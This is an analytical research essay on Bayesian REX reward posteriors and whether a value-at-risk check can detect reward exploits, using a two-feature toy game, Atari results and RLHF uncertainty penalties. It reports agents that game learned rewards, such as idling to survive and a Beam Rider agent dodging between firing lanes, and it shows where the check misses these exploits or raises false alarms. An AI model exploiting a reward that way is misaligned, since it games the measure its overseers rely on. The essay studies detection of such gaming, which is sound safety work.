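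Bayesian REX uses returns without subtracting a reference, which in effect compares each episode with an empty one whose feature counts are all zero. Uncertainty about the value of surviving therefore counts against every long episode. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an extreme version of this problem. Shifting all features by a constant can change which option a worst-case planner picks, though it doesn't change the choice of a planner that maximizes expected return. If the shift sets one option's features to zero, the worst-case planner will pick that option unless the alternative is better under every sampled reward.

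However, a reference does not prevent the false alarm in the two-feature game. The skilled policy's feature counts differ from the best demonstration's by (0, 27), and the 0.05-VaR of that difference is −15.9. The policy gains only points, and the preferences do not establish that points are good when time stays the same.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) applies the same principle with a different measure of distance. It also assumes a linear reward, but it defines the set of plausible weights using the covariance of features in supervised fine-tuning responses, the example answers that a language model learns from before reinforcement learning. A response that differs from those examples has an uncertain reward, even if it is better than all of them.

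The variance alone doesn't determine whether uncertainty should count for or against a policy, so someone has to choose. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows this for language models. Their training usually maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. If the reward for a response has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², one derivation replaces the reward with μ + σ²/(2β) and another with μ − σ²/(2β). Here β is the strength of the penalty, not the β of the Bradley–Terry formula. The first derivation treats the policy as the result of Bayesian inference, averaged over the uncertain reward. The second assumes that an adversary can make the rewards worse but is penalized for departing from the posterior.

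Hahami and colleagues recommend subtracting the uncertainty term to protect against reward hacking. They support this with a derivation rather than an experiment, and they note that the correction is only as informative as the posterior behind it. They also describe a weakness of penalizing variance. If eight of ten reward models rate a response highly and two rate it badly, a large enough variance penalty gives it a lower score than any of the ten did. The 0.05-VaR can't do this, because it is always the return under one of the sampled rewards, but it still treats all disagreement as a reason for caution.

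### An exploit that passes

Now suppose the demonstrators play slowly, taking ten units of time for each point. Their feature counts are (10, 1), (20, 2) and (30, 3), ranked in that order. The single condition is now 10 cos θ + sin θ > 0, which allows angles from about −84.3° to 95.7°. The true reward, at 90°, is still in this range but close to the edge.

The idle policy is unchanged. The skilled policy again survives as long as the best demonstrator and scores ten times as many points, so its feature counts are (30, 30).

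| Policy | Feature counts (time, points) | Mean | Standard deviation | Rewards giving a negative return | 0.05-VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst demonstration | (10, 1) | 6.4 | 3.1 | 0% | 0.8 |
| Best demonstration | (30, 3) | 19.2 | 9.3 | 0% | 2.4 |
| Idle policy | (1000, 0) | 633 | 314 | 3% | 57 |
| Skilled policy | (30, 30) | 20.9 | 21.5 | 22% | −21.4 |

The rule now misclassifies both new policies. It passes the idle policy, which looks better than every demonstration both on average and at the 5th percentile, and flags the skilled one.

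Only the rewards between 90° and 95.7° penalize staying alive, which are 5.7° out of 180°, or about 3% of the allowed rewards. The 5th percentile ignores the worst 5%, which includes all of them, so it corresponds to a reward that gives the idle policy a small positive amount for each unit of time. The slow demonstrations take so long to earn each point that nearly every reward that ranks them correctly gives time a positive weight.

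With the slow demonstrations, the idle policy's posterior standard deviation is 314, about 34 times the best demonstration's, but its mean is 33 times as high, so its spread relative to the mean is almost the same. The outcome depends on this ratio. If the returns followed a bell curve, the 5th percentile would be the mean minus 1.645 standard deviations, which is negative whenever the standard deviation exceeds 61% of the mean. The ratio is 48% for all the demonstrations. For the idle policy it is 121% with the balanced demonstrations and 50% with the slow ones. For the skilled policy it is 103% with both.

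Episode length alone doesn't reveal an exploit, because multiplying Φ by ten also multiplies the mean, the standard deviation and the 0.05-VaR by ten. Extra length therefore makes the VaR larger in magnitude but doesn't change its sign. With the balanced demonstrations, idling has a 0.05-VaR of about −0.59 per unit of time, so it looks worse the longer it lasts. With the slow demonstrations the figure is +0.057, so idling overtakes the best demonstration after 42 units.

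Researchers found the same limit in image classifiers. An ordinary neural network becomes almost certain of its answer when its input is far from its training data. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that a Gaussian distribution over the weights of the last layer is enough to keep its confidence below certainty. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, explain why some overconfidence remains. As the input moves away from the training data, the network's average output grows in proportion to the distance, and the variance grows with the square of the distance. The standard deviation therefore grows only as fast as the average, and confidence levels off at a constant instead of falling to chance. Their remedy adds infinitely many features, which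 make the variance grow with the cube of the distance. They applied it to classifiers. For rewards, variance that grew that fast would make the check flag every sufficiently long episode, good or bad.

In the two-feature game, the idle policy's 0.05-VaR is negative if the demonstrators take less than about 6.3 units of time per point and positive if they take more. A lower percentile raises this threshold. At the 1st percentile, the idle policy would have a value at risk of −68 with the slow demonstrations, and the rule would catch it, but it would still pass if the demonstrators took 100 units of time per point. A lower percentile also causes more false alarms, since a policy then looks risky if just over 1% of the allowed rewards give it a low value.

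The closest Atari result to this is from Breakout, where Brown and colleagues found that the do-nothing policy had a slightly higher 0.05-VaR than their weakest reference policy.

### What one more label does

Another thousand demonstrations with equal amounts of time and points would give the same condition, cos θ + sin θ > 0, and leave all the figures in the first table unchanged. Only data that compares policies in directions the existing data leaves undetermined can reduce the uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues therefore ask people about the pair whose feature difference the earlier comparisons cover least, measured by the same distance as in the penalty.

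In the two-feature game, a comparison between the idle policy and a demonstration fits that description. Suppose someone watches the idle policy and labels it worse than all three balanced demonstrations. The worst demonstration, with feature counts of (1, 1), sets the strictest condition, sin θ > 999 cos θ. Only angles from 89.94° to 135° satisfy it, so one label removes three-quarters of the remaining rewards. Labeling the skilled policy better than all three would instead remove the rewards below 0°, as the table also shows.

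| Added label | Idle policy: mean | Idle policy: 0.05-VaR | Skilled policy: mean | Skilled policy: 0.05-VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | −588 | 14.9 | −15.2 |
| Idle policy is worst | −372 | −679 | 25.9 | 20.0 |
| Skilled policy is best | 300 | −619 | 22.6 | 6.5 |

Either label corrects the false alarm. Labelling the idle policy also makes its mean negative, so nobody would choose it. If the skilled policy is labelled instead, the idle policy keeps its high mean and very low 0.05-VaR, so the rule still flags it. With the slow demonstrations, labelling the idle policy worst corrects both mistakes. The idle policy's mean falls from 633 to −49, and the skilled policy's 0.05-VaR rises from −21 to 27.

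However, nearly all the rewards that remain after the label penalize staying alive, and the true reward, which neither rewards nor penalizes survival time, is at the very edge of the range. A player who survives for 1,000 units of time and scores 300 points is by far the best in the example under the true reward. After the label on the idle policy, with balanced demonstrations, this player has a mean of −102 and a 0.05-VaR of about −458. Under the posterior, the idle policy is now bad, but much of that is due to its long survival, not only its lack of points. A label on a good long-lived player would correct this, and Brown and colleagues added one label of each kind in Breakout.

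Someone also has to watch the idle policy before labeling it, so the check must flag it first. The check flags it with the balanced demonstrations but not with the slow ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot had the same difficulty with good things that nobody had tested. They expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the main use of a reward posterior.

### Reading the mean and the spread together

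A policy's posterior mean return can be high or low compared with the reference policies, and its spread can be wide or narrow compared with its mean.

If the mean is high and the spread is wide, the policy collects a lot of something that the preferences favor, but in a combination that they don't cover. The idle and skilled policies both fit this pattern with the balanced demonstrations, as did the Breakout player with 40 bricks. These numbers are a good reason to watch and label the policy, but they can't show whether it is an exploit.

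A high mean with a narrow spread indicates that the policy does more of what the demonstrators did, in similar proportions. A slow player with feature counts of (300, 30) fits this description and is ten times as good as the best slow demonstration. The idle policy also fits it when the demonstrators are slow. A narrow spread shows that the sampled rewards agree, but they can agree because the demonstrations paired a useless feature with a useful one, or because all the samples share an error. Someone still has to watch the policy in these cases, and they are where the spread gives the least warning of that need.

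When the mean is low and the spread is wide, the policy does little that the preferences favor and a lot whose value they leave uncertain. Such a policy may be bad, but not always. With the slow demonstrations, a policy with feature counts of (3, 30) scores ten times as many points as the best demonstrator in a tenth of the time, yet its mean is only 3.8 and its 0.05-VaR is −28. The rule doesn't flag it, because its mean is below the best demonstration's, and anyone who ranks policies by mean or VaR would discard it. An agent trained on the average reward would have little reason to find it.

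A low mean with a narrow spread is the easiest result to interpret, since the sampled rewards all score the policy low. The main doubt is whether the features capture what the policy does well, because anything the embedding leaves out can't widen the spread.

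## Results on five Atari games

Brown and colleagues tested the check on five of the eight games from the 2019 work: Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They reused the same twelve recordings for each game. The best recording scored 32 in Breakout, 84 in Enduro, 600 in both Seaquest and Space Invaders, and 1,332 in Beam Rider. They derived the preferences from the hidden game scores, so every label was correct, whereas human judges would probably make some mistakes. They ran the sampler separately for 200,000 steps on each game and ran each policy for 100 episodes.

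### Four policies of known quality

Brown and colleagues saved the reference policies A to D after 25, 325, 800 and 1,450 training updates on the real score. They took the Enduro snapshots later, between 3,125 and 4,875 updates, because the agent took much longer to start scoring in that game. Policy A is barely trained and averages 1.9 points in Breakout. Policy D beats the best recording in four games and roughly equals it in Space Invaders, so the posterior has to extrapolate a little to rank it.

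In Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro and Space Invaders, the posterior mean return and the 0.05-VaR both ranked the four policies correctly. In Seaquest, both ranked A and B below C and D but did not separate C from D, whose true scores differ by only about 20 points.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because better players also last longer. Ranking the snapshots by average episode length alone puts 28 of the 30 pairs (six per game) in the right order. Of the other two, one is a tie in Enduro, where A and B both last 3,322.4 steps, and one is an error in Space Invaders, where C outlasts D by 22 steps but scores slightly less. A small fixed reward for every step would have ranked these policies almost as well as the posterior did.

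Brown and colleagues noticed the correlation with length and built a policy to exploit it. Their *no-op policy* always chooses the "do nothing" action. If the learned reward favors survival, a policy that survives without playing should get a high predicted return and a true score of zero.

### Doing nothing

Idling prolongs the game only in Beam Rider, Seaquest and Breakout, so the no-op policy could be an exploit only in those three. In Beam Rider, once the player's ship has been hit, no more enemies arrive until the player moves, so the game runs until the emulator times out after 99,994 steps. The idle submarine in Seaquest also reaches that limit. In Breakout the player never releases the ball, so nothing happens, and the 2020 figures use 7,000 steps of this. In Enduro the car creeps along the track and loses the race after 3,322 steps, about when policy A does. In Space Invaders the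 aliens shoot the stationary player, and the game ends after 504 steps, sooner than for any of the snapshots.

The table compares the no-op policy with the weakest and strongest reference policies, A and D, and with the mean and MAP policies where Brown and colleagues evaluated them. The last column shows the result of the earlier rule, which flags a policy if its mean is above D's and its 0.05-VaR is below A's.

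| Game | Policy | Posterior mean return | 0.05-VaR | True score | Steps | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 480.6 | 1,373 | – |
| | D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 | 2,965 | – |
| | No-op | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 99,994 | yes |
| Seaquest | No-op | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 | 99,994 | no |
| Breakout | A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 203 | – |
| | D | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 | 1,021 | – |
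| | MAP | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 | 8,780 | yes |
| | No-op | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 7,000 | no |
| Enduro | A | 324.7 | 48.2 | 7.3 | 3,322 | – |
| | D | 526.2 | 192.9 | 199.8 | 3,888 | – |
| | Mean | 1,206.9 | 547.5 | 496.7 | 7,249 | no |
| | MAP | 395.2 | 113.3 | 133.6 | 3,356 | no |
| | No-op | 245.9 | −31.7 | 0 | 3,322 | no |
| Space Invaders | A | 45.1 | 20.6 | 195.3 | 550 | – |
| | D | 150.5 | 63.8 | 598.2 | 848 | – |
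| | Mean | 417.4 | 171.7 | 1,143.7 | 1,886 | no |
| | MAP | 360.2 | 145.0 | 928.0 | 1,630 | no |
| | No-op | 18.8 | 3.8 | 0 | 504 | no |

Beam Rider is the successful case that Brown and colleagues report in the main text. The no-op policy has the highest posterior mean of the five policies, nearly twice D's, but its 0.05-VaR is far below that of every other policy. Its mean is high only because its episodes are long. Per step, it earns about a nineteenth of what D earns, and it would need some 56,000 steps to match D's total. Its 0.05-VaR would be below A's after any number of idle steps, because the 5th percentile is negative per step.

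The check fails on Seaquest. The no-op policy scores no points, yet its mean and its lower bound are both far above those of the snapshots. Its 0.05-VaR is 34% of its mean, which is not unusual, since the figure ranges from 15% to 59% for the reference policies in the other four games. In terms of the two-feature game, the sampled rewards score doing nothing as if it were more of what the demonstrators did. Fewer than 5% of the sampled rewards can give the no-op policy a negative return, and the check cannot detect those.

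In Breakout, the rule missed the no-op policy, whose 0.05-VaR of 1.0 is only slightly above A's 0.5. That small gap depends on the choice of reference policy and the number of steps. A is so weak that it makes a lenient benchmark. If the worst reference policy had been B, whose 0.05-VaR is 3.7, the rule would have caught the no-op policy. But the no-op policy was stopped after 7,000 steps. The screen barely changes while the ball is unreleased, so each further step should add about the same features, and the return under every sampled reward should grow in proportion. Over the 99,994 steps used in Beam Rider, the 0.05-VaR would then be about 14, more than twice D's, and the rule would have missed the no-op policy with any reference policy from A to D.

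In Enduro and Space Invaders, both the mean and the 0.05-VaR rank the no-op policy last. (The captions of both tables describe it as having a high predicted mean, apparently carried over from another game.) Since the mean alone would rule it out, these two games don't test the check. In Enduro, much of the predicted return comes from playing time alone. The no-op policy plays for as many steps as policy A and gets three-quarters of A's predicted return.

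### Agents trained on the learned reward

A check that catches exploits is useful only if it also accepts real improvements. The mean policy and the MAP policy are the test cases for this because their true scores beat the best recording in all five games, though the MAP policy does so by only 6 points in Seaquest.

The paper mislabels these agents in places. Its main results give the mean policy 487.7 points in Enduro and the MAP policy 135.0, but the appendix swaps these scores in two comparisons and in its discussion of Enduro, which describes the MAP policy as playing more than twice as well as D. The separate Enduro evaluation, with 496.7 for the mean policy and 133.6 for the MAP policy, and the Space Invaders evaluation both agree with the main results, so the table above keeps those labels. In Beam Rider, the order of the two agents differs between the main results and a later appendix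 table, but their scores are close and have standard deviations of around 2,000 points over 30 episodes, so a difference of a few hundred points could easily be noise.

In Enduro and Space Invaders, the posterior ranks the learned policies correctly. Enduro's mean policy scores about six times as much as the best recording and has the highest mean and 0.05-VaR in its table. Enduro's MAP policy is mediocre, and the posterior places it between B and C, which matches its true score. In Space Invaders, both learned agents rank above D on both measures, in the right order. None of these agents trained on the real score, so this is good evidence that the posterior can rank policies that do better than the demonstrators.

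The rule raises a false alarm on Breakout, where it flags the MAP policy. That policy scores 401, ten times as much as D, and has the highest mean in the table, but its 0.05-VaR is the lowest, at −370.2. Brown and colleagues suggest that the recordings, which reached 32 points at best, never showed anyone hitting the top layers of bricks. If so, the preferences can't exclude a reward under which only the lower bricks should be hit, and the posterior is uncertain about something the MAP policy learned to do well. The preferences do give strong evidence that missing the ball and losing quickly is bad, and the no-op policy never misses a ball.

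This explanation is plausible, but another fits the result equally well. Many of the Breakout features drift steadily during a game, and the MAP policy plays for 8,780 steps, compared with 1,021 for D. Posterior uncertainty about the value of those drifting features would also give a long game a very wide spread, whichever bricks the player had hit. Brown and colleagues tested their explanation by adding two ranked recordings, one from the MAP policy and one from the no-op policy. This corrected both predictions, but it would have done so under either explanation, because the MAP recording contains both the top bricks and the late-game screens.

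### Counting hits and false alarms

The no-op policy is a real exploit in three games, and the rule detects it in one of them, Beam Rider. The rule also flags one of the five learned agents, which is a false alarm because all five improve on the recordings. If B replaces A as the worst reference policy, the rule detects two of the three exploits and still raises one false alarm, but the second detection depends on the shortened Breakout run.

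The sample is very small and incomplete. With two learned agents per game, ten could have been evaluated over full episodes, but Brown and colleagues report posterior figures for only five. Figures are missing for both agents in Beam Rider and Seaquest, and for the mean policy in Breakout. The gap in Beam Rider matters most, because the only exploit the rule caught was in that game, and the learned agents there score more than 5,500 points, over twice as much as D. If they had passed, the rule would have caught an exploit and cleared an improvement in the same game. Breakout is the only one of the five games where the table contains both an exploit and a learned agent that plays well, and the rule misjudges both.

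The rule compares each policy with only two others. A broader comparison of the two statistics checks, for every pair of policies in a game, whether each statistic ranks the two policies in the order of their true scores.

| Game | Pairs | Misordered by the mean | Misordered by 0.05-VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Breakout | 15 | 4 | 6 |
| Enduro | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 21 | 0 | 0 |

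The mean and the 0.05-VaR rank the policies identically in Enduro, Space Invaders and Seaquest, and in Seaquest both rank the no-op policy first. In Beam Rider, the 0.05-VaR moves the no-op policy from first to last, which makes the whole ranking correct. In Breakout, it improves the ranking by moving the no-op policy from second to fourth of six, but it also moves the best player from first to last. Choosing the Breakout policy with the highest 0.05-VaR would mean choosing D, which scores 41 points, over the best player, which scores 401.

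Brown and colleagues also examined this trade-off by varying the risk tolerance δ, the percentile at which they read off the bound, from 0 (most cautious) to 1 and selecting the policy with the best bound at each setting. In Beam Rider one policy dominated the others. In Breakout a higher tolerance led to policies with higher true scores. Lowering the percentile below the 5th would not remove the false alarm, since the MAP policy's return there is at most −370.2. It could catch the no-op policy in Breakout, and possibly the one in Seaquest, but it would rely on values further into the tail of the distribution, which 200,000 steps of a slowly moving sampler estimate less well.

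### The workshop version gets the opposite result in Breakout

A year earlier, Brown and Niekum had run much the same experiment for a workshop, using the same recordings. They reported the no-op policy only for Breakout, where the check worked.

| Game (2019) | Policy | Posterior mean return | 0.05-VaR | True score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | A | 0.8 | −1.7 | 2.2 | – |
| | D | 21.5 | 11.6 | 43.8 | – |
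| | Mean | 88.1 | 25.2 | 392.5 | no |
| | MAP | 2,030.4 | 75.7 | 419.7 | no |
| | No-op | 6,256.2 | −134.9 | 0 | yes |
| Beam Rider | A | 6.2 | 0.8 | 471.3 | – |
| | D | 20.7 | 9.6 | 2,618.5 | – |
| | Mean | 97.4 | 61.2 | 878.7 | no |
| | MAP | 76.7 | 46.5 | 1,842.6 | no |
| Enduro | A | −12.0 | −163.0 | 7.7 | – |
| | D | 56.7 | −132.8 | 215.6 | – |
| | Mean | 164.1 | −156.0 | 450.1 | no |
| | MAP | 208.6 | −176.5 | 569.7 | yes |
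| Seaquest | A | 21.3 | 9.6 | 327.3 | – |
| | D | 44.6 | 19.3 | 886.7 | – |
| | Mean | 63.1 | 27.5 | 967.3 | no |
| | MAP | 56.8 | 24.1 | 570.7 | no |
| Space Invaders | A | 21.5 | −0.4 | 186.0 | – |
| | D | 81.2 | 34.0 | 602.3 | – |
| | Mean | 257.2 | 113.6 | 1,437.5 | no |
| | MAP | 246.2 | 109.0 | 1,440.2 | no |

In the 2019 Breakout figures, the 0.05-VaR bound ranks all seven policies, including B and C, in the order of their true scores. The no-op policy has by far the highest mean but a bound of −134.9, and both learned agents, which score about 400, have higher bounds than D. The 2020 figures come from broadly the same method and the same recordings, but there the bound does not flag the no-op policy, and an agent that plays as well as the 2019 learned agents gets the worst bound in the table.

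Several things changed between the two versions:

- The 65 features of 2019 came from ranking alone, without the four other training tasks of 2020.
- The absolute values of the weights summed to 1 in 2019, and their squares did in 2020.
- The 2019 prior was uniform over all weights, without the 2020 condition on the worst recording.
- The sampler ran for 100,000 steps in 2019 and 200,000 in 2020, and the number of episodes per policy rose from 30 to 100.
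- The Breakout no-op run lasted 99,994 steps in 2019 and 7,000 in 2020.

The change in run length can't explain the reversal, because it doesn't affect the sign of an idle policy's 0.05-VaR. If the 2019 no-op policy had run for only 7,000 steps, its 0.05-VaR would still be about −9 and its mean about 440, so the rule would still flag it. The sign depends on whether more than 5% of the sampled reward functions give idling a negative return, which was true in 2019 but not in 2020.

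The new prior pushes in that direction, since it removes some of the rewards that penalise every step. But Beam Rider had the same prior in 2020, and the no-op policy's bound there was extremely low, so the prior can't be enough by itself. The norm may also matter. With 65 features, weights whose absolute values sum to 1 can be up to eight times shorter than weights of length 1, so for the same β they produce smaller differences in return and the preferences rule out fewer reward functions. The features changed too, which changes what the posterior can be uncertain about. Brown and colleagues compared their ways of training the features by how well the resulting agents played, but not by the bounds. Neither version changes these settings one at a time, so the cause is unknown.

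This matters more for the check's reliability than the number of hits does. None of the changes concerned the idea behind the check, and most were improvements or reasonable engineering choices. Someone who adopted the method after reading the 2019 Breakout result would have had no warning that different features might reverse that result.

The other four games in the workshop appendix have no no-op policy, but Beam Rider provides an arguably more informative case. Its mean policy scored 878.7, less than the best recording and about a third as much as D, and only 44 in its worst episode. It survived for 8,228 steps against D's 2,963. Its posterior mean return is nearly five times D's, and its 0.05-VaR is more than six times D's. By the definition used here, this is an exploit, which reinforcement learning found without anybody intending it. The lower bound was meant to expose it but ranks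 it as the safest policy in the game. Brown and colleagues later mention an agent from an earlier version of their method that stayed alive in Beam Rider by moving back and forth between two of the enemies' firing lanes, though they don't say whether it was this one.

The MAP policy in Seaquest is a milder case of the same problem. It scored 570.7, below the best recording and well below B, C and D, but it has a higher mean and a higher 0.05-VaR than any of them. Survival can't be the reason here, since its episodes are slightly shorter than D's. The learned reward was too high for something the policy did, and so were the sampled rewards.

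The 2019 Enduro figures contain a second false alarm. Every policy there has a negative 0.05-VaR, and the best player, the MAP policy with 569.7 points, has the lowest and is flagged by the rule. The mean policy, which scored 450.1, avoids being flagged by 7 points. Of the fifteen pairs of policies in that game, ranking by the mean misorders one and ranking by the 0.05-VaR misorders nine, which is worse than chance. The 2020 version did not have this problem in Enduro.

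Eight of the ten learned agents in the workshop version beat the best recording. The rule flags one of those eight and neither of the other two. The only exploit it detects is the Breakout no-op policy, which the researchers wrote by hand and which differs from ordinary play about as much as a policy can.

### Reuse, but no replication

No replication of the five-game evaluation appears to have been published. The closest work is *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), which reuses the reward posterior to train policies instead of judging finished ones. Its method, PG-BROIL, trains a policy to do well both on average and under the less favourable sampled rewards.

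One of its experiments uses Atari Boxing, where the score is the number of punches landed minus the number taken. The agent received three preferences over weak demonstrations, and Bayesian REX inferred a posterior over rewards with only three binary features: whether the agent hit its opponent, whether it got hit, and whether it kept its distance. The average reward and the most likely reward both put a high weight on hitting and did not account for the danger of standing close enough to be hit. The policy that PG-BROIL trained against the whole posterior tried both to land punches and to avoid them. It averaged 23.9 points (standard deviation 13.5), while the other five entries in the comparison averaged between −15.0 and 1.7. The averages come from three training runs, and the PG-BROIL figure uses the best setting for balancing average against worst-case performance.

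In Boxing, disagreement between the sampled rewards revealed a real danger that a single reward did not capture. But a person had chosen the features, and one of the three represented that danger. The Atari agents of 2019 and 2020 had to rely on whatever 64 or 65 numbers a network had extracted from the screen.

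## Equal-length comparisons and added labels

Several of the misjudged Atari policies stay alive for a long time without playing well. Brown and colleagues tried two remedies, comparing episodes of equal length and giving the sampler ranked episodes from the policies it had misjudged.

### Staged play

One of the researchers played three of the games in several deliberately different styles, and the team computed each recording's return under the sampled rewards. Each figure comes from a single episode in one style, not an average over 100.

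In Space Invaders, the player has to shoot the aliens and avoid their fire. "Good" was an honest attempt. "Every other" shot only the aliens in the second and fourth columns, "hold 'n fire" fired rapidly without dodging, and "shoot shelters" attacked the player's own barriers. "Flee" kept moving and never fired, "hide" sat behind a barrier, "miss" fired but tried not to hit anything, and "pessimal" steered into enemy fire. The last two columns cover only the first 600 steps of each recording. (One caption gives 6,000, but no recording lasted that long.)

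| Style | True score | Steps | Mean | 0.05-VaR | Mean, 600 steps | 0.05-VaR, 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 515 | 1,225 | 198.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 | 22.8 |
| Every other | 315 | 728 | 56.2 | 25.9 | 34.6 | 15.0 |
| Hold 'n fire | 210 | 638 | 44.3 | 18.6 | 40.9 | 17.1 |
| Shoot shelters | 80 | 712 | 47.0 | 20.6 | 33.0 | 13.3 |
| Hide | 0 | 938 | 83.0 | 39.0 | 32.4 | 13.8 |
| Miss | 0 | 867 | 66.0 | 29.9 | 30.0 | 11.3 |
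| Flee | 0 | 722 | 45.1 | 19.8 | 31.3 | 11.9 |
| Pessimal | 0 | 266 | 0.5 | −13.2 | – | – |

Over full episodes, "hide" and "miss" score no points but outrank "every other", which scores 315. "Hide" also has a higher mean and 0.05-VaR than policy A, which averages 195 points in this game. The lower bound does not reveal the problem, because for "hide" it is 47% of the mean, the highest proportion of any style. Relative to the mean, the sampled rewards therefore vary less for hiding than for good play.

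Cutting the recordings to 600 steps puts the three best scorers on top. Among the seven styles that lasted that long, 18 pairs have different true scores. The mean and the 0.05-VaR each misorder eight of those pairs over full episodes, but only one and two, respectively, over 600 steps. The one error they share over 600 steps, ranking "hold 'n fire" above "every other", may be the correct order, because the paper repeats the full-episode scores beside the 600-step predictions and "every other" had 128 more steps in which to score. The margins are thin, though. "Shoot shelters" is above "hide" by only 33.0 to 32.4 on the mean and is below it on the 0.05-VaR.

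Dividing each return by the number of steps would not have worked as well, because the learned reward is higher late in the game, whatever the player does. "Hide" earned 0.088 per step over its full episode and "every other" earned 0.077, so "hide" would still have ranked higher. "Hide" earned 32.4 in its first 600 steps and 50.6 in the remaining 338. The late rate, 0.15 per step, is nearly three times its earlier rate and almost twice what the good player earned per step at the start. Truncation helps because it compares policies over the same stage of the game as well as the same number of steps.

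The recordings of the other two games already had equal lengths, and the posterior ordered them correctly. In Beam Rider, four playing styles recorded for 1,000 steps each scored 1,092, 396, 176 and 0, and their 0.05-VaRs were 5.8, 4.5, 2.4 and 0.8. The player who scored 176 moved and fired constantly while trying not to hit anything, so the posterior did not simply reward activity. In Enduro, four styles recorded for 3,325 steps each scored 177, 44, 0 and 0, and their 0.05-VaRs were −113.2, −130.4, −160.6 and −214.3, with the lowest VaR going to a player who rammed other cars.

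In Enduro, trained policy A scores 7.3 points in almost exactly the same number of steps as the human player who scored 177. Yet A has both the higher mean (324.7 against 246.7) and the higher 0.05-VaR (48.2 against −113.2). The paper mentions only one posterior for this game, and if both sets of figures come from it, that posterior ranks a capable human below a very weak program. Every recording used to train the features came from a program, so human driving may simply be unfamiliar to the network, a problem that equal-length comparisons can't correct.

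### An exploit that an agent found by itself

The no-op policy is an artificial exploit, but the Beam Rider agent found its own, staying alive between two firing lanes by alternately pressing left and right. It had trained with an earlier version of Bayesian REX, without the full set of auxiliary training tasks. Brown and colleagues compared the first 2,000 steps of its play with the first 2,000 steps from the MAP policy and from an agent trained on the real game score.

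| Agent | Posterior mean return | 0.05-VaR | True score in 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the game score | 36.7 | 19.5 | 2,135.2 |
| MAP policy | 68.1 | 38.1 | 649.4 |
| Dodging agent | 28.8 | 10.2 | 2.2 |

Both measures correctly rank the dodging agent last because the comparison is at equal length. The spread contributes little, since the mean alone gives the same order and the agent's 0.05-VaR is 35% of its mean, which is ordinary for a reference policy. The paper gives no full-length figures for this agent, but at the same rate its mean would overtake policy D's after 4,000 steps, and its 0.05-VaR would overtake D's after about 6,200. Beyond that point, the flagging rule would not flag it.

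The test is also easier than it looks because the dodging agent learned to exploit the earlier version's reward, while the posterior used to evaluate it came from the later version. A harder test would use an exploit found by an agent trained on the same posterior.

### What a common length hides

In the same comparison, the posterior wrongly gives the MAP policy nearly twice the return of the agent trained on the game score, although the MAP policy scores less than a third as much over those 2,000 steps.

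The posterior's order is probably right over a whole game, because the MAP policy scores more than twice as much as policy D. Policy D was trained on the game score and scores about as fast as the agent in the table. The MAP policy scores slowly but survives for a long time, with games of about 11,000 steps in one of the paper's tables. (Another table gives 708 steps, which is impossible for a policy that needs 2,000 steps to score 649.) A comparison of the first 2,000 steps leaves out that survival, which is its main strength.

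Truncation also excludes players who die early. "Pessimal" lasted only 266 steps, so it could not be included in the 600-step comparison, even though its early death was the clearest sign of how badly it played. Whoever truncates the episodes has to decide whether staying alive is part of the task. In Space Invaders it partly is, because a player must be alive to shoot. But that is a judgment about the reward, and it was supposed to come from the posterior.

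Comparing policies at equal episode lengths would also miss some idle policies. If the no-op policy's return grows in proportion to episode length, as it should in Breakout, we can scale that return down to the length of policy D's episodes.

| Game | Length of D's episodes | No-op mean at that length | D's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,965 | 3.0 | 57.6 |
| Breakout | 1,021 | 6.0 | 13.9 |
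| Seaquest | 2,265 | 56.0 | 55.8 |

The comparison exposes idling in Beam Rider and Breakout, but in Seaquest the average reward per step is as high for doing nothing as for competent play. The scaled 0.05-VaR is a little better, since it places the no-op policy (19.1) below D (25.3), but still well above A (10.8). Correcting this requires new information about idling.

### Labelling the misjudged policies

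In Seaquest, Brown and colleagues added a single 3,000-step segment of the no-op policy to the ranked recordings and ran the sampler again. The no-op policy's 0.05-VaR fell from 842.5 to −578.2, and its mean fell from 2,471.6 to −321.7. In Breakout they added two episodes, ranking one from the MAP policy above the twelve recordings and one from the no-op policy below them. The MAP policy's 0.05-VaR rose from −370.2 to 289.1, and the no-op policy's fell from 1.0 to −13.5. The mean and the 0.05-VaR then both put all six Breakout policies in the order of their true scores.

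In Seaquest, the single label about idling had the side effect of lowering policy D's mean predicted return from 55.8 to 3.2. This put D below B and C, although D has the best true score. The error is small because the three true scores are close. The 94% drop suggests that most of D's predicted return had been a reward for elapsed time.

These improvements are weaker evidence than they appear, because the policies that improved are the ones that received labels. Once a person has ranked an episode of the MAP policy above everything else, the likelihood favours rewards that give that episode a high return. Other episodes of the same policy resemble it, so their returns rise too. This shows that the sampler can fit the new label and that the 64 features can distinguish idling from playing, but not that the label made the posterior more accurate about anything else. Policies A to D received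 no labels, but both measures had already ranked them correctly in Breakout, so their order there could not improve.

A stricter test would label one policy and evaluate another. In Breakout, the mean policy was an obvious candidate because it also scored about 390 points, but the paper gives no posterior figures for it before or after relabelling. Evaluating a second exploit, such as a player who keeps the ball in play without aiming at bricks, would have tested the label on the no-op policy in the same way.

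Brown and colleagues describe the result as motivating a "human-in-the-loop approach", but they do not report training an agent on the updated reward. After adding the labels, they reran only the sampling, which takes minutes, and left the feature network unchanged. A new agent would be optimized for the corrected reward, including any errors that remain in it. The two-feature game gives some reason for concern, because labelling the idle policy worst left almost only rewards that penalize survival.

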